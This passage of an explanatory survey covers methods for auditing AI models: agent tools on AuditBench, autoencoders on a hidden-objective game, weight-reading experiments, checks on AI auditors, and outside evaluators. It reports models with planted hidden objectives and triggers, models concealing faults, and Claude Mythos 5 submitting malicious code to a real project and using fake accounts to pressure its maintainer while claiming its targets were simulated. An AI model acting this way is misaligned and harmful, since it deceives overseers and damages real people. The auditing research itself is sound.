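| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
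| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose first words the agent supplies, with the same help | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the first three tools without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to parameters or activations. Asking the model to write the user's next message works because the model tends to imitate the conversations it was trained on. The model that flattered Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies.

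White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on models that had been penalised in training for confessing. In one favourable case, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder. It found the bias in 15 runs when it supplied the first words of replies, with the helper model.

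Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it. The agent never used the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. Agents also sometimes had the right evidence but misinterpreted it. Petri's summaries directly described one model growing drastically more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but agents mistook this for flattery.

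Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, and the agent gets ten guesses, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

### The root cause without the training data

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in sentences, on the Marks game. Bricken and colleagues' agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. An interpretability tool that works only when trained on the model's training data might be little more than an elaborate way of searching that data.

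In the new trial, the researchers removed that advantage by training both kinds of autoencoder on general text alone. The natural language autoencoder still started as a copy of the suspect model, so its parameters already contained some information about the study. An auditor of a real model would also start from a copy, which requires access to the model's parameters.

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it was unfamiliar with the paper that had introduced the game. It had to find the root cause and as many quirks as possible. In a typical successful run, the agent asked the audited model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and then read descriptions of the model's activations across the reply. Some of these descriptions referred to the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases.

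Agents could identify the root cause using only conversation and these descriptions, without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. The descriptions also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case. They had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects those biases.

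The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. They also did not help agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training. Those agents searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, which mostly looked for the cause in the later stages.

The choice of layer also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained autoencoders two-thirds of the way through, the usual position in their other experiments, the output mentioned particular biases but never reward models in general. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read and might have to train autoencoders at several.

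The scoring also involved judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that the researchers had adjusted to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They tuned the rubric until Claude's grades matched their own on 22 reports, then used it unchanged for all the runs. A grader with no stake in the method would make the comparison more convincing.

### Reading weights or running experiments

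In November 2026, researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work out what small networks do by reading their weights, which are most of a network's parameters. Critics objected that the report did not distinguish reading the numbers directly from analysing them with code. Liu and Yang (2026) separated the two in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain to predict who would die within a month. They planted an artificial relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that rises only once a laboratory value exceeds 6.

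GPT-6 Astra then had to explain each network. In some runs, it received the weights as text and worked unaided. In others, it could run calculations and see the weights. In the rest, it could run calculations but could only query the network for predictions.

| Weights in the network | Unaided, weights as text | Calculator and weights | Calculator and queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
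| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 2,817 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Unaided, Astra could reliably read networks of only up to roughly a thousand weights. On larger ones, it sometimes abandoned the full calculation and worked out how the prediction changed around one typical patient, which is weak evidence about patients who differ from that one. With a calculator, it found every planted relationship and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship. Seeing the weights made no measurable difference.

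Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. Using a calculator, Astra found the affected group in all six runs, including three without access to the weights. A short script found the group in under a second but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. The script was written to search for that kind of group, whereas Astra had to design its own search.

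Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a written protocol for radiotherapy requests and the weights of networks meant to follow it. Working without tools, the model named the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks. It did much worse on the five networks that had no fault. It cleared two without being prompted for a final answer and a third only tentatively. It wrongly reported a fault in the fourth and proposed a repair that would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth.

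Opus 5.5 also missed the hidden trigger in two of the three networks that had one. These networks wrongly approved requests with a missing structure if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Volumes could range from 80 to 400, so fewer than two of 150 evenly spread requests would fall in that window. The model again found one of the three triggers when it could query the networks but not see their weights. Running all 21 networks on about 400,000 requests each and comparing the answers with the protocol exposed every fault in 0.4 seconds.

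For networks like these, an auditor gains more from computing power and a clear rule to test against than from the weights. A hospital could run this audit without asking the vendor to disclose its model. The result applies only partly to language models. Liu and Yang's networks have at most 20 inputs and respond smoothly, so a few well-chosen experiments reveal most of what they do. A language model has far too many possible prompts for a few experiments to do the same, and no written protocol defines "safe". AuditBench suggests that clever queries are often enough when a fault shows up in ordinary answers. Internal access can help in cases like the Marks game, where agents could see the quirks in the model's answers but needed the descriptions, or the training data, to find what connected them.

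### Checking what an AI auditor reports

Agents can examine far more material than people can, but people can't then read all the material behind the agents' conclusions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a case. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into real systems because a configuration mistake left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic first used an agent to search for affected transcripts, scanned about 141,000 transcripts, and found three incidents. The agent's search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

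Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Someone who wants to rely on that result could ask another AI model to check Claude's work, but would then have to trust the second model. The need to trust yet another model ends only when people can test something themselves, such as a prompt that an agent supplies to reveal a fault. A report that nothing is wrong gives people nothing similar to test, so they have to judge it by how well the agent finds faults in general.

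Finding the four known incidents again is a small test of that kind. But a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic could get a better estimate by hiding a few hundred invented incidents among the real transcripts and counting how many Claude flagged.

Random spot checks by people can show how often an agent's findings are wrong, but they are almost useless for finding rare incidents that the agent missed. If people check 300 of the agent's findings at random and all are correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its findings are wrong. But if the agent missed 100 incidents among the 481 million transcripts, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have only about a 1 in 480 chance of including any of them.

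Agreement between methods can also support a report if the methods fail for different reasons. Two scans that each miss 10% of incidents will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same incidents. Two copies of Claude are likely to miss the same problems, and if both had the same hidden objective, the one acting as auditor could do well on every planted fault and still not disclose that objective. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, descriptions of its activations suggested a cause that people then found in the training data.

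Publishing a test with planted faults can also spoil it, because later auditors, whether people or AI agents, may already know about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, had to choose an auditor that had not learned about the Marks game.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A success rate on planted faults applies to a new model only if that model's faults are about as easy to find as the planted ones. AuditBench provides evidence that the difficulty varies a great deal. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had not been penalised in training for confessing. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had been penalised for confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The 29-point difference is larger than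 the gain from adding the best tool to ordinary chat.

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers plant faults with short, narrow training, which changes a small and recognisable part of the model's representations. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread more widely. But natural faults could be easier to find because the model may not have been trained to conceal them.

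Auditors have used the same methods to find faults that arose naturally. Bricken and colleagues' conversational agent detected unusual behaviours in Claude 4 models before their release, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the developers then described publicly. The methods' success rate on natural faults is unknown, because nobody knows how many the auditors missed.

### An attack on a real software project

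In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a serious, naturally occurring fault during a cybersecurity test in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

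Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 in which the model took such actions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. AISI published its own investigation on the same day. Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had run the test, so each had a reason to favour a particular explanation. This made AISI's investigation a useful check on Anthropic's.

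AISI's researchers replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as in the original incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An auditor who believed the written reasoning would have attributed the attack to an honest misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

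Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised the test, and good behaviour in the same test fits both explanations. Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by suppressing the newer models' awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and seeing whether the attacks return.

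### Evaluators inside the companies

An investigation like this depends on records that developers normally keep private. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies could redact information from the published report. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this, but without METR's statement they could not tell whether a company had removed the worst findings.

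METR got broader access when Anthropic asked it to investigate the cybersecurity break-ins. The agreement, which Anthropic described in September, let METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information. It ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed.

The outside investigation was useful before it produced any findings. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its agent had missed, which included the fourth incident.

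In late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI placed outside evaluators inside their companies. These evaluators can ask staff why they dropped a test or changed a training run, reasons that may not appear in any transcript. Their independence depends on who chooses what they see, who can cut passages from their reports, and whether the company can end the arrangement after unfavorable findings.

### Testing what the developers understand

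Evaluators who interview staff may find that no one can answer their questions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each said that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." It also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

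Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether people understand the work they have approved. An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. The people responsible must explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. The team must include someone who understands each key aspect, but no single person has to know everything.

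Contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process they followed, and to have good familiarity with the results and their analysis. If they fall short, they must stop developing that contribution and hold back any release that depends on it until they have corrected the problem. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release and would have to withdraw affected releases.

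Auditors could detect a widespread problem by checking a random sample of a team's contributions. If the team did not understand one in five of them, a sample of ten would include at least one of these 89% of the time. A sample that size would probably miss a single badly understood change among hundreds, though, and one such change could introduce a serious fault. A team might also pass an audit by memorising an AI-written summary. Auditors could guard against this by asking what would happen if some part of the design were different, which is close to Wilkenfeld's test of understanding.

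Contributors do not have to explain the model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. Nobody can yet give such explanations for a large model, so Bodkin and colleagues could hardly require them. A team could therefore pass every comprehension audit and still release a model with a hidden objective.

The proposal could still help the teams that run auditing agents. Their scans and graders are also software, and AI may have written much of it. Before relying on a report that 481 million transcripts contain no further incidents, an outside auditor could ask the people responsible which transcripts the search left out and how they know.
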